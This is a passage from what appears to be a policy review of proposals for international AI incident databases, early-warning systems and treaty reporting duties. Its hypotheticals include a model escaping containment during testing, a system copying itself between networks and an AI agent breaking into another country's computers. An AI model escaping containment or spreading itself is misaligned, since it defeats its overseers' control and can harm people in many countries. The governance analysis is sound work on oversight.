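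The registry of AI systems would rank them by how many people they affect, how many hours people spend with them, and how much is at stake. Combining it with the incident database could be valuable because analysts could use the hours to calculate incident rates, though Mulgan and colleagues do not mention this use. Ten incidents are less alarming in a system that people use for a billion hours a year than in one with a few hundred users. The ranking criteria would also tend to leave out a new model that only its developer's staff are using, even if it is the most capable in the world. The registry would "ideally" come with rules on access to models for outside scrutiny, which is the closest the proposal comes to a demand on developers. Mulgan and colleagues do not explain how a body without enforcement powers would make developers comply.

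The observatory would also analyse the reports in its database. Its annual report would discuss patterns, the choices facing governments, and forecasts for technologies likely to go live in the next two or three years. Quick assessments would cover new developments between annual reports. Governments are the main audience, and the annual report is meant for global debate, but Mulgan and colleagues leave open who could read the individual entries. A detailed account of how AI helped to make a pathogen, which is their own example, might help someone else do the same, so the database would probably need a public part and a restricted part.

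They also hope that standardised reports would reduce miscommunication between countries in an AI arms race. This is plausible if one government might otherwise mistake another's accident for an attack, but the report would have to arrive within hours and the worried government would have to believe it. A scientific body that gathers reports from whoever offers them is not well placed to provide that speed or credibility. Like Chesterman's agency, the observatory is *named*, though it comes closer to *specified*.

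### The Carnegie Council's four registries

*A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023), published a day before the observatory article, proposes a Global AI Observatory as one of five parts of a larger structure. The other four would be a technical organisation that identifies widely accepted standards, a governance body with limited enforcement powers, a set of certification methods, and software or hardware tools for auditing AI systems. The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a nonprofit, wrote the framework with the engineering association IEEE after two expert workshops, in which Mulgan took part.

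This version of the observatory would maintain four registries:

- adverse incidents;
- new, emerging and, where possible, anticipated applications of AI;
- the history of AI systems, including tests, updates and the experience of states that have deployed them;
- the provenance of data, code and models.

The Council explains that regulators could use the first two registries together to deal with potential harm before a new system is released. For instance, if a company planned to use AI to manage hospital drug orders, a regulator could look up what had gone wrong in similar uses. The history of AI systems would help countries that cannot afford to do their own evaluations. If a model failed in one product, the provenance records could show which other products contained it. A list of incidents alone would not allow this, so combining the registries is a strength of the design.

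The Council describes its incident registry in much less detail than Mulgan and colleagues describe theirs. It asks for standardised reporting on AI systems, with updates "in as close to real-time as possible", so that governments can coordinate a response before significant harm occurs. States would presumably report their own experience, but the Council does not specify who must report adverse incidents. Real-time updates would be of little use if developers waited months to report a problem.

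Another obstacle is that the reporting covers only AI systems "released and deployed", which would exclude an accident during training or testing even if the developer were willing to report it. The registry of anticipated applications would not fill this gap, because it covers expected uses of AI.

Unlike Mulgan and colleagues, the Council proposes some enforcement, through a separate body that would promote compliance with global standards for ethical and responsible AI. If a standard required developers to report incidents, this body could put pressure on those that did not, but the Council does not propose such a standard. It admits that its skeleton "begs countless questions" about how the mechanisms would work, and this is true of incident reporting, which it names but does not explain.

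### Functions for an international safety institute

Leone De Castris and Thomas (2024), in *The potential functions of an international institution for AI safety*, started from the tasks an institution might perform. They studied how international bodies handle safety in adjacent policy areas and what the new national AI safety institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States were doing. They sorted the resulting functions into three domains: technical research and cooperation, safeguards and evaluations, and support for policymaking and governance.

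Hatz groups them with others who would combine lessons from several precedents, including the IAEA, the IPCC, CERN (the physics laboratory) and ICAO (the aviation body). The IPCC and CERN are models for assessing and conducting research, while the IAEA and ICAO also deal with accidents. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares existing regimes and lists "authoritative investigations of safety incidents" among the tasks of ICAO and its maritime counterpart. None of the three designs above includes such investigations. Their databases would record reporters' accounts of incidents, but nobody would be responsible for establishing whether those accounts were true.

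Leone De Castris and Thomas address the need for international processes to identify and assess potentially harmful AI capabilities. Such a capability is a hazard in Wei and Heim's terms, but incident records would be a useful check on the assessments. They could show whether the capabilities that worried evaluators had caused problems in practice, and which kinds of problems the evaluations had missed.

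Leone De Castris and Thomas stress that these functions do not require a new international body. Under this modular approach, governments could attach an incident clearinghouse to something that already exists. The network of national AI institutes would be a candidate because, as Chesterman and Hall point out, it is already developing shared approaches to measurement and evaluation. An institute that tests a developer's models may also hear about the developer's accidents, but it may do so in confidence. Each country would have to decide what its institute could pass on, and a clearinghouse would need an agreement on this before the network could supply it with much information.

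### What a database can collect without a duty to report

Existing databases give some idea of what an observatory could collect through voluntary reporting. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares two of them, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Anyone can submit an incident to either, though there is no incentive to do so, and reviewers check submissions before publication. In May 2024 the AI Incident Database held 657 incidents and AIAAIC held 905. Their data fields differ, so combining them would take some work.

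The AI Incident Database began as "a humble spreadsheet" (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*) and had gathered 6,173 reports by May 2026. (The earlier figure counts incidents, not reports, so the database did not grow almost tenfold in two years.) The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a third collection, the AI Incidents Monitor, which scans 150,000 news sources around the world. These collections were built without a treaty or developers' permission. An international observatory could take over their records and publish from them in its first year.

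A clearinghouse or observatory that relied on existing incident databases would have the same gaps they do. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that these databases rely on news articles, and that data on non-public incidents may be crucial for monitoring and for estimating risk. The databases also miss some public harms because, as TIME reported, journalists cover only some incidents, and only some of those reach the AI Incident Database.

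Journalists are also more likely to cover a failure at a famous company than the same failure at an obscure one, and a death than a narrow escape. If the count doubles in a year, incidents may have doubled, or people may have used AI more, or editors may have become more interested in it. The database also groups very different technologies together, from chatbots to autonomous vehicles, and the researcher Simon Mylius told TIME that this makes trends very hard to see. Mulgan and colleagues' standardised entries would help with the grouping problem but not with the others.

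*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, finds that frontier AI developers learn about AI-specific failures, attack patterns and incident response "in isolation" and share these lessons "inconsistently, if at all". Among its priorities, it ranks better information sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

If a model under test escaped its containment (the measures that keep it from reaching outside networks and systems) and an engineer stopped it before it did any damage, there would be no victim to complain and no story for a journalist. Chesterman's agency would learn of the escape only if the developer told its government and the government treated it as a threat to other countries, or if somebody considered the model "rogue". The Carnegie Council's registry covers systems already in use, so it would leave out a model still being tested. Mulgan and colleagues'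 observatory might hear from a whistleblower, but otherwise it would depend on the developer to volunteer the information. Until the incident was reported, other developers may be using the same test software without knowing about the escape.

Secrecy is only one reason incidents go unreported. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) finds both that incidents "are detected too late" and that it is difficult to give people effective incentives to disclose them. A duty to report addresses the second problem but not the first, because developers cannot report incidents they have not noticed.

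National reporting laws could supply some of the missing information, although, according to TIME, the EU and California laws cover only the most serious or safety-critical incidents. If national authorities shared the reports they received, an observatory would get more reports of disasters but still none of most near misses. Neither observatory proposal provides for this sharing, but both date from July 2023, before California passed its law or the EU finished its own.

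The OECD argues that there must be a central repository and a shared method of reporting, whether each country makes reporting voluntary or mandatory. This seems right, since otherwise nobody could compare reports from different countries. But a shared form, such as the framework the OECD released in early 2025, does not by itself oblige anyone to fill it in. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* adds that any protocol would have to specify which information goes to whom, and what type and magnitude of incident requires a report. Chesterman, Mulgan and colleagues, and the Carnegie Council do not go into this detail.

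### The case for starting without enforcement powers

Mulgan and colleagues asked so little of developers because they saw shared facts as a necessary condition for more serious regulation later. Governments, they argued, cannot sensibly regulate what they do not understand. A body limited to facts also leaves each country free to set its own priorities. They expected China to restrict political content and the United States to want as much freedom as possible, but both could use the same data. Since no country benefits from out-of-control AI, all would have some reason to join. In a version of the article for MIT Sloan, Mulgan, Siddharth and colleagues called the observatory "the most feasible step" for this stage.

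The Carnegie Council also argues that an existing neutral organisation could host an observatory almost immediately, while political disagreements over technology would slow the creation of a new global body.

In 2021, Chesterman criticized less ambitious proposals for lacking "normative teeth" and wanted the agency he proposed to rest on the public authority of states. But he accepted that stricter laws and stronger institutions attract fewer participants. He and Hall now propose starting with a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and companies, and building legitimacy over time.

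A body without enforcement powers might also receive information that governments and developers would hide from an agency that could punish them. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws a similar lesson from aviation, where airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate. Without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators to politicise them.

These are good arguments for an observatory, but they support its incident database less well than the rest of its work, partly because they rely on a comparison with the IPCC. The IPCC can draw on a large body of published research, and climate scientists can measure temperatures without oil companies' consent. *International AI Institutions* reports an objection from Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who warned that research on digital technologies often faces restricted access to data. An accident inside an AI laboratory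 is an extreme case of this, because the developer may hold all the evidence. Mulgan and colleagues acknowledge that much of the most important work in AI is "kept deliberately secret", but their only specific suggestion for obtaining information about it is whistleblowers.

The aviation argument also depends on someone having enforcement powers. Pilots report to NASA partly because the regulator has promised them leniency. An observatory cannot promise leniency on penalties that national governments impose. Those governments would have to make the promise themselves, and they would first need laws under which hiding an incident leaves a developer worse off than reporting it. An observatory could start with public records before any of this was in place. To learn about near misses inside frontier developers, it would need member states to require domestic reporting and agree to pass the reports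 on.

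## Early warning and emergency coordination

A database can take months to process a report and still be useful, but a warning has to arrive while people can still act on it. Suppose the file-management tool from the earlier example is still deleting backups when its developer notices the fault. Companies in other countries could save their backups by switching the tool off if someone told them that day, but an observatory's next annual report would reach them too late.

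*International AI Institutions* lists early warning among the tasks of bodies for stabilisation and emergency response. Such a body would also create "common knowledge of an emergency", meaning that every government knows what has happened and knows that the others know. Without this common knowledge, a government might mistake an accident for an attack. Scharre, Horowitz, Khan and others had a similar worry about military AI. They proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, partly modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, to make it clearer whether a human intended what an autonomous system did.

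A complete warning system has five steps:

1. Detection: someone notices that an AI system is causing serious harm or is about to.
2. Notification: the developer or user tells a national authority, which tells an international body.
3. Assessment: experts work out what is happening, how bad it is and who else is at risk.
4. Alert: the international body warns those who are at risk.
5. Assistance: governments and companies help to stop the harm and repair the damage.

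The steps can overlap. Under the 1986 Convention, for example, a state has to notify others of a nuclear accident even if it has not yet established the cause.

### Noticing an emergency and reporting it

The first people to notice an emergency would usually work for the developer or for a customer that uses its system. As The Future Society points out, customers see the damage but lack the technical knowledge to explain it, and developers, who know how the model works, don't know what happens when customers use it. Confidentiality clauses typically stop them from looking at each other's data.

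Journalism and lawsuits are usually too slow to raise an alarm, and a regulator could not easily tell a real emergency from a rumor on social media. The Future Society recommends that the law require monitoring of high-risk systems after release, with automated reporting channels. Companies would also give staff a protected way to raise the alarm when their managers do not respond. For the most powerful systems, regulators would have confidential access to records of how developers use them internally, because dangerous behavior often appears first in internal use. These recommendations drew notable support, but no formal agreement, at a closed-door session with 36 experts from 12 countries.

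The Future Society recommends requiring immediate reports of severe incidents and providing voluntary channels for reporting near misses and early warning signs. International institutions would set up secure channels for incidents that affect several countries. These channels would link national reports to an international body, a link the observatory proposals lacked.

But the duty would cover only incidents and accidents "that have already occurred". The 1986 Convention also covers releases of radioactive material that are likely to occur, and an AI version would need something similar. Otherwise an escape from containment that has not yet done any damage might count only as a near miss, and the developer would not have to report it while a warning could still prevent all the harm.

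A reporting law also has to specify what happens to a developer that reports. The Future Society points out that neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 settles whether disclosure should bring automatic regulatory consequences or merely add to the evidence. Automatic penalties seem like a mistake for emergency notices, because a developer's lawyers would want to review every notice before it went out. A government could still punish the developer after an investigation.

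### Issuing an alert and contesting it

Gutierrez (2024), in *Coordination, Cooperation, Urgency*, proposed a multilateral organisation to deal with "shared large-scale high-risk harms" from AI. It would identify where such harms might come from, coordinate responses and enforce them. He chose a high threshold so that countries with very different needs could agree on a fairly narrow agenda. The organisation would cover narrow systems as well as frontier AI, because both can cause harm on this scale.

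In an earlier version of his plan, which *International AI Institutions* summarizes, a permanent secretariat would draw on a network for information and enforcement, and could issue alerts called "red notices" about dangerous AI systems. The name comes from Interpol, whose red notices tell police forces worldwide that a member country wants someone arrested.

Having the secretariat issue these notices is important because the forum of member states would decide by supermajority, and a warning that had to wait for a vote could arrive after the damage. Governments might also hesitate to vote for a warning about a product from an ally or one of their own companies.

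A mistaken notice could ruin a developer, particularly a small one with a single product. Gutierrez's plan therefore includes an arbitration board, where private developers could contest notices and member states could bring complaints. The summary does not specify how quickly the board would rule or whether a notice would stay in force until then.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep the notice in force during a complaint, require the board to rule within days, and let the secretariat withdraw the notice as soon as the developer shows that it has fixed the fault. Suspending the notice during a complaint would let any developer stop the warning just by filing one. But if the notice stayed in force through a year of arbitration, a developer could lose its customers even if it won the case. The developer would know far more about its system than the secretariat, so the board would also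 need a way to deal with a developer that withholds evidence.

A red notice names a system, whereas The Future Society recommends that trusted intermediaries collect reports from companies and governments and share them in anonymised or aggregated form. Cybersecurity already has such intermediaries, called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers. Companies would probably be more willing to report to them than to a body that names their products. An anonymised alert is enough when many products share a weakness, because each developer can check its own. But the owners of the backups could not learn from it which tool to switch off, so an emergency body would probably need to issue both named and anonymised alerts.

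The body would also have to know whom to warn. According to The Future Society, investigators often cannot tell which system was involved in an incident, how it had been modified or where else it is running. The organization wants governments to require public registration of AI systems in high-stakes fields, with a register that records who developed and deployed each one and how it has changed. An emergency body could use such a register to find the developers and deployers it needs to contact.

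International alerts already exist in other fields. *International AI Institutions* suggests the World Health Organization's "public health emergency of international concern" as a precedent that writers on AI had not yet used. Sepasspour proposed an AI Ethics and Safety Unit within the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, drawing on a UN early warning system for food safety. Food alerts may be a better model than police notices because they are used to stop people using a product, even if nobody is guilty of anything.

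### Organising the response

*The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) proposes a Geotechnology Stability Board that would pool expertise and resources "to preempt or respond to AI-related crises", with support from national regulators and standard-setting bodies. Its model is the Financial Stability Board, in which central bankers, finance ministries and regulators look for weaknesses in the global financial system and coordinate action on them.

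The comparison with finance makes sense because failures can spread in both fields. When a large bank fails, its lenders may fail too, and a fault in a model that thousands of companies rely on could reach all of them at once. Bremmer and Suleyman consider the largest technology companies systemically important, as some banks are, and want a "single, direct line" from the Board to these companies.

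A direct line between the Board and the companies could save hours compared with going through several national authorities. Bremmer and Suleyman describe it as a way for the Board to reach the companies, to make enforcement and crisis management more effective, but they do not require companies to use it to report emergencies. With such a requirement, the Board would not have to wait for a government to decide whether an event was serious enough to pass on.

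The Board would also be responsible for open-source AI. If someone uploaded an "extremely dangerous" model, the Board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so. Bremmer and Suleyman do not explain who would judge how dangerous a model is, or by what test. The Board would need to act quickly, because anyone who had already downloaded the model would still have it. They note that Meta's Llama-1 leaked within days of its debut, and that governments can do little to stop models from spreading after training. The power to take models down might therefore be useful for only a few hours after an upload.

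Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, describes a more modest role. The IAEA has an Incident and Emergency Centre that helps spread information quickly in a nuclear crisis, and the agency lets countries request assistance. Wasil suggests that a similar body for AI could ensure that crisis communication channels work and that developers have emergency response protocols. It would do much of its work before an emergency and would not need the power to take AI systems down. The article mentions this role only briefly, as it is mostly about verification.

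Assistance may be harder to organise for AI than for nuclear accidents. Many countries have radiation specialists, but often only the developer's engineers will understand a frontier model well enough to explain why it is misbehaving. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a forum post, notes that no technical capacity is ready to diagnose and contain harm from AI, and that no international body is responsible for coordinating a response. An emergency centre could arrange in advance for developers and cloud companies to lend experts to affected countries. For incidents with open-source models, it would have to find experts elsewhere, because the original developer may have no relationship with the people running the model.

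### The UN Advisory Body's two reports

In December 2023, the UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body published an interim report whose central proposal was to strengthen international governance through seven critical functions, including horizon scanning for risks (UN, 2023). ComplianceHub.Wiki's *The United Nations has established an AI Advisory Body* lists "Reporting and peer review" as another. Horizon scanning comes before the first of the five steps because it looks for dangers that have not yet appeared. Pauwels had proposed something similar, a Global Foresight Observatory to help countries prepare for the effects of new technologies.

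The UN AI Advisory Body's final report of September 2024 is organised largely around new bodies and programmes rather than functions. Its proposals include an international scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a standards exchange and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. The report also discusses an international AI agency, but under a heading phrased as a question.

Risk monitoring seems to have moved to the scientific panel. CEPA's *UN Attempts AI Power Grab*, a hostile commentary, describes annual reports from the panel on emerging risks and a policy dialogue twice a year. That schedule may suit slow developments, such as steady improvement in models' biology capabilities, but an emergency would be over long before the next report. The AI office looks like the most natural emergency contact point of the bodies in the final report, because a permanent staff could respond on any day.

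### Preparing before an emergency

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) examines how a crisis could lead to global coordination, much as Chesterman expected a crisis to lead to notification duties. But if governments wait for a crisis, they will have to draft the rules while dealing with it.

Chatham House recommends preparing texts in advance. States could start drafting now and leave the difficult questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty until they approve the text and bring it into force. This should make it easier to begin, but it could also just postpone the delay, since governments that agree on contact procedures could still disagree about who pays or who may give orders.

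Some preparation would not require a treaty. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents. When a crisis affected their mandates, organisations could use these arrangements and protocols without waiting for states to agree. The UN office would still have to decide what counts as a cross-border incident, how soon it should be told of one and what information it needs.

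At least one country, China, has gone further in its national preparation. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how a Chinese standards committee released a draft guide to emergency response for generative AI services in December 2024 and the official version in September 2025. In September 2024, Chinese experts including Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan had joined others abroad in asking governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness". A national guide can help establish who would warn other countries, though it is not itself an international warning system.

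Most of the designs leave out the details that an official on duty would need in order to send or act on a warning:

| Text | Trigger | Deadline | Required information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gutierrez, 2024 essay | Shared large-scale high-risk harms | None | None |
| Bremmer and Suleyman | AI-related crises; upload of an extremely dangerous model | None | None |
| Wasil | None beyond "emergency scenarios" | None | None |
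| The Future Society | Severe incidents and major accidents that have occurred | "Immediate" | Corrective actions |

The summary of Gutierrez's red notices gives no deadline and doesn't list what a notice should contain. His plan, the Geotechnology Stability Board and Wasil's emergency body are all named but not described in detail. The Future Society comes closest to specifying a duty, but "immediate" could mean an hour to a regulator and a week to a developer. The only item it wants companies to include is an account of how they will prevent similar incidents, which belongs in a follow-up report.

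### Whether a warning would come in time

An international body might be too slow to respond to an emergency. *International AI Institutions* raises this objection to emergency response in general, because coordinating and carrying out effective countermeasures may be very difficult or take far too long once a dangerous system is in use. The Future Society suggests that for serious incidents, detecting a problem and then responding may be inadequate even if detection is fast. A faulty system on millions of devices can do widespread damage before anyone understands what is happening.

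Political disagreement can add to the delay. Wasil points out that the IAEA cannot intervene directly when a country breaks the rules and must refer the matter to its member states and the UN Security Council. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has the same problem: it suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for violating the ban on chemical weapons, but Russia blocked stricter measures in the Security Council. An AI emergency body that needed the Council's approval to act could be blocked in the same way, especially if the developer were American or Chinese.

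Governments could remove much of the delay in emergency coordination by deciding in advance who contacts whom and who can make which decisions. The Future Society observes that uncertainty about authority wastes critical time in a crisis, and it recommends emergency powers with clear activation thresholds and named leaders. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons provides some evidence that this can work internationally. Its members have agreed to challenge inspections, which can begin within 12 hours of notification. Issuing an alert should be quicker because nobody has to travel and an alert does not oblige any government to act.

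This reply is convincing for notification and alerts, but much less so for the other steps. A list of contacts does not help anyone notice a fault sooner or stop a system that is already copying itself between networks. For those cases, The Future Society recommends automatic "circuit breakers", like the ones that halt trading when markets fall too fast. A developer would set thresholds in advance, and its system would stop when it crossed one. An international body could not act as quickly, but it could tell other developers that a circuit breaker had tripped and why.

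The value of an alert depends partly on who can switch the system off. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can withdraw it for everyone at once, and the alert mainly helps other developers avoid the same fault. If thousands of organisations run their own copies of an open-source model, nobody can recall it, and each organisation has to act. A warning that arrives a day late could still protect those the fault has not yet reached. The objection that warnings would come too late is therefore strongest for a system that spreads by itself within hours, and fairly weak for a fault that harms one user after another over several weeks.

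Gutierrez expected a multilateral system to take years to set up, even if work began at once, and he accepted that an influential group of countries might have to start without the rest. Such a group could begin with a regularly tested contact list and a short form for the first notice of an incident. The Future Society recommends realistic drills, warning that staff forget their emergency training and that rapid advances in AI make protocols obsolete. An international drill could start with an unannounced call at night to check whether each national authority answers and can reach the developer's engineers.

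## Reporting duties in proposed AI treaties and international projects

Several draft agreements and detailed plans for joint international AI projects contain reporting duties, some with exact thresholds and named recipients. Most of these duties concern training runs, chips or breaches of the agreement. Hardly any concern accidents, even though a duty to report accidents would have to be in writing and these texts should be the easiest places to find one.

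### Reports on training runs

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose giving a single institution a monopoly on advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) Member states would fund MAGIC, share the benefits of its research, and stop everyone else from training models above a certain size. Size is usually measured by the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used in training. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest requiring cloud-computing companies to block training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

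One proposal describes two thresholds in a footnote. Developers above the lower threshold would face closer monitoring, "stringent reporting" and regular audits by their own country. Training above the higher one would be illegal by default. Another footnote suggests that governments could require data centres to disclose large training runs, which an international regime could then audit.

Hausenloy and colleagues do not say what a "stringent" report would contain. The duty to report depends on the size of a training run, so the reports would presumably describe the run. A country could also require reports of accidents, but nothing in the plan obliges it to. The only accident they discuss is a powerful model leaking out of MAGIC, for which they propose security measures, not a duty to report the leak.

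The monopoly makes this omission more serious, because the most dangerous accidents would probably happen inside MAGIC. Its scientists would do compartmentalized work on systems cut off from the internet, and could be imprisoned for breaking their non-disclosure agreements. *Taking control* (2023), by Miotti and Wasil, describes the same institution with closed-off facilities, security clearances and an isolated network. These measures would make leaks less likely, but they would also discourage engineers from telling a member government about a near miss. Hausenloy and colleagues provide no protected channel for such reports.

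If MAGIC were a single laboratory with a monopoly, it would have no other developers to warn. But Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction, which would need to learn from each other's mistakes. Even if there were only one site, the governments paying for MAGIC would have a strong claim to know about its accidents.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed much more exact duties. Its researchers expect that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles that would halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and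 hold vetoes over its decisions. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work.

Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. States must report any run above 10²² FLOP to the Technical Body before it starts, whether the state or a private company conducts it. The report must include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then approve the run in writing. If a state discovers a run above the thresholds that it was unaware of, it must report and halt it.

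The Technical Body may monitor approved training runs, which might reveal some incidents. It can pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". A model that tried to break out of its test environment would surely qualify. An order to pause a class of runs would also warn other developers using the same method, which makes this power more useful for dealing with incidents than anything in MAGIC.

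However, the inspectors would have to notice the problem themselves. The developer has to report changes to the training procedure, but the article does not require it to report that something went wrong.

The draft does even less about models already in use. Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of existing AI, so their draft allows it to run on monitored chips. The monitoring checks for prohibited activities such as large-scale training. In the earlier example of an AI tool that deletes backups in six countries, the model would be running legally, and nobody would have to report the damage.

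To Scher and colleagues, the AI of August 2025 did not seem obviously capable enough that everyday use would speed up the development of superintelligence much. That may justify light monitoring under a treaty against superintelligence, but it does not justify ignoring other kinds of harm.

### Reports on discoveries and breaches

Article IX comes closest to a duty to report accidents. Each state would set up a domestic agency with secure infrastructure for "reporting and containment of inadvertent discoveries" that fall under the treaty's restrictions on research. The agency would send its reports to the Technical Body's Research Controls division. For example, a team working on medical AI might accidentally find a way to train any model with a tenth of the usual computing power. The discovery itself would cause no damage or injury, but the treaty's thresholds would stop working if the method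 spread.

Under Wei and Heim's definitions, this discovery is a hazard, not an incident. The article is less exact than the rules on training runs because it requires states to build a reporting system without specifying who must report or how soon.

Scher and colleagues cite as models the US government's instructions on spills of classified information and the Department of Energy's Occurrence Reporting and Processing System. The department uses that system for accidents at its sites, among other events, so Scher and colleagues could have based a broader reporting duty on it.

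Article X sets out whistleblower protections in far more detail than the observatory proposals do, while the MAGIC proposal offers its staff none. The article covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and anyone else with material information. They could report to the coalition or to any member state, confidentially and, if they wish, anonymously. Non-disclosure agreements could not stop them from reporting, and states would offer asylum to them and their families.

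The protection applies to reports of "actual, attempted, or planned violations of this Agreement" and of other activities that seriously risk human extinction. An engineer who reported a serious accident at a law-abiding company might therefore have no protection. Adding "serious accidents" to the list would fix this with little extra work, because the channels and safeguards would already exist.

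Article XI would let a state question another member after an accident, if the situation is ambiguous or the other member may not have complied. That member must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain within five days. Scher and colleagues adapted this from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and shortened the deadline because digital developments spread quickly. If an AI agent from one country broke into computers in another, the victim's government could try to use this procedure. But it would have to notice the attack and guess where it came from, and the other government could reply that the treaty doesn't cover the matter.

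The treaty's penalties could also discourage honest reporting. Under Article II, training that exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". States may respond to attempts to build superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on the hardware. A government that finds one of its companies has crossed the limit by mistake must report it, even though the breach will be assumed to be such an attempt. The draft reduces this problem by letting the Technical Body approve the run's resumption, but a government would probably want a firmer assurance before disclosing a frightening accident.

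The draft treaty does not address AI incidents, despite its many reporting duties. An appendix of immediate steps for governments includes hotlines between the United States and China and "scenario-based incident response capabilities", but these are preparations for responding to incidents, and no international body would receive reports. This omission doesn't necessarily mean that Scher and colleagues oppose incident reporting. They expect separate agreements to cover different parts of their plan, as happened with nuclear weapons, and an agreement on incidents could be added.

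### Duties that could come in a later protocol

A treaty can also leave its obligations vague on purpose. *Beyond a piecemeal approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, examines framework conventions, in which states first accept broad obligations and later specify them in separate protocols. The UN's climate convention is a well-known example.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 paper by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, proposes a framework convention for AI. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published it. The convention would address three challenges: realising and sharing the benefits of AI, reducing its global risks, and making legitimate decisions about it.

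The proposal includes a Protocol on AI Safety, which would help governments and others collaborate "to prevent and mitigate severe AI risks to global public safety". A duty to report incidents would fit this objective, but the objective does not imply one, because governments could pursue it entirely through tests and bans.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals since 2023, explains that Cass-Beggs and colleagues would sort AI models by risk rather than computing power. Only a joint international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models with "unacceptable" risk until adequate controls became available. Assigning models to these levels requires judgement, and incident reports on similar models would help officials do so, especially where tests before release had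 missed something.

A framework convention would let states promise now to notify each other of serious AI incidents and leave the definition to a protocol, which they could revise as the technology changes. The risk is that states never agree on the protocol, leaving the promise without effect. Villalobos and Maas recommend listing the intended protocols at the start, with timelines for negotiating them, and settling the means of verification and implementation in advance. The 1986 Convention on nuclear accidents did not rely on a later protocol.

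Scholefield and colleagues also cite *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and Newport, on how to decide which models a treaty should cover. Miotti and his co-authors prefer training compute to parameter count because compute is easier to monitor, and they seem open to measures based on training data.

The review's main topics are thresholds, requirements for developers, types of agreement, scientific consensus, standards, audits, verification and incentives. The reviewers were looking for common components, so the absence of incident reporting from this list suggests that it was not prominent in the proposals. But the absence is weak evidence about any single proposal, because a summary of a plan's thresholds can easily leave out a clause on accidents. It would be a mistake to conclude from the review that *A Narrow Path* or the Framework Convention omits incident reporting.

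### Reports of harm

Scholefield and colleagues write that companies "should be required, and citizens enabled, to report incidents of harm caused by AI". Their reason is that reports could build political support for stronger measures. Many proposals aim to prevent harm before it happens, but the public and politicians may respond only to evidence of concrete harm.

In the proposal for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, incident reporting is part of the groundwork that countries should lay before the treaty, not one of the treaty's listed provisions. The treaty would set a compute threshold and require audits of the models above it and of their developers' security and governance. If the national AI safety institutes decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that its development stopped. Cloud companies would report their customers' use of compute "to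 a designated authority".

If reports of harm help to bring a treaty about, they should be at least as useful once it exists, so it is strange to consider them only before then. The institutes would have to judge whether a model is too dangerous to develop further, and accidents with similar models would be some of the best evidence. The governance audits might uncover a few of these accidents, since auditors could review a developer's emergency procedures and safety culture, but only when an audit was due.

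The plan's one sentence on incidents also leaves out who would receive the reports, how soon they would be due and what they would contain. It covers only incidents of harm, so a company would not have to report a near miss. The plan counts as *named* only because of a measure outside the treaty.

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a memo about a page long, contains a far more exact plan. It has no named author, institution or date, but it probably dates from 2025 or later because it mentions a Chinese AI safety association that started that year. Nothing in it indicates that a government or research institute supports it, and it deserves attention only for its content.

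Under the proposal, each government would tell the other about any incident in which an AI system causes:

- death or serious harm to more than one person;
- economic losses of more than $200,000; or
- a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour.

The government would report within 48 hours of the incident, through existing secure contact points. It would send a short summary that includes a model card (a standard description of the AI model) and describes the nature of the failure, its impact, whether the problem is contained and the follow-up measures. Sharing this information is mainly meant to prevent escalation and further damage. According to the memo, without such a system one country could misread the other's small AI failure as a deliberate act.

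Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. A joint working group of developers from both countries would review the reports, and national institutes would coordinate the exchange. In time, an international institute could take over.

The memo answers all seven questions about an incident function, so it counts as *specified*, but some of the answers are poor. An accident that kills one person does not meet the first condition. The second condition covers a software fault that costs a bank $200,001, and in economies as large as these two it could produce more reports than anyone could review.

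The 48-hour reporting deadline runs from the incident rather than its discovery, so a government that learned of an incident on the third day would already be late. The system is for harm during deployment, so it would not cover near misses or an escape from containment during testing.

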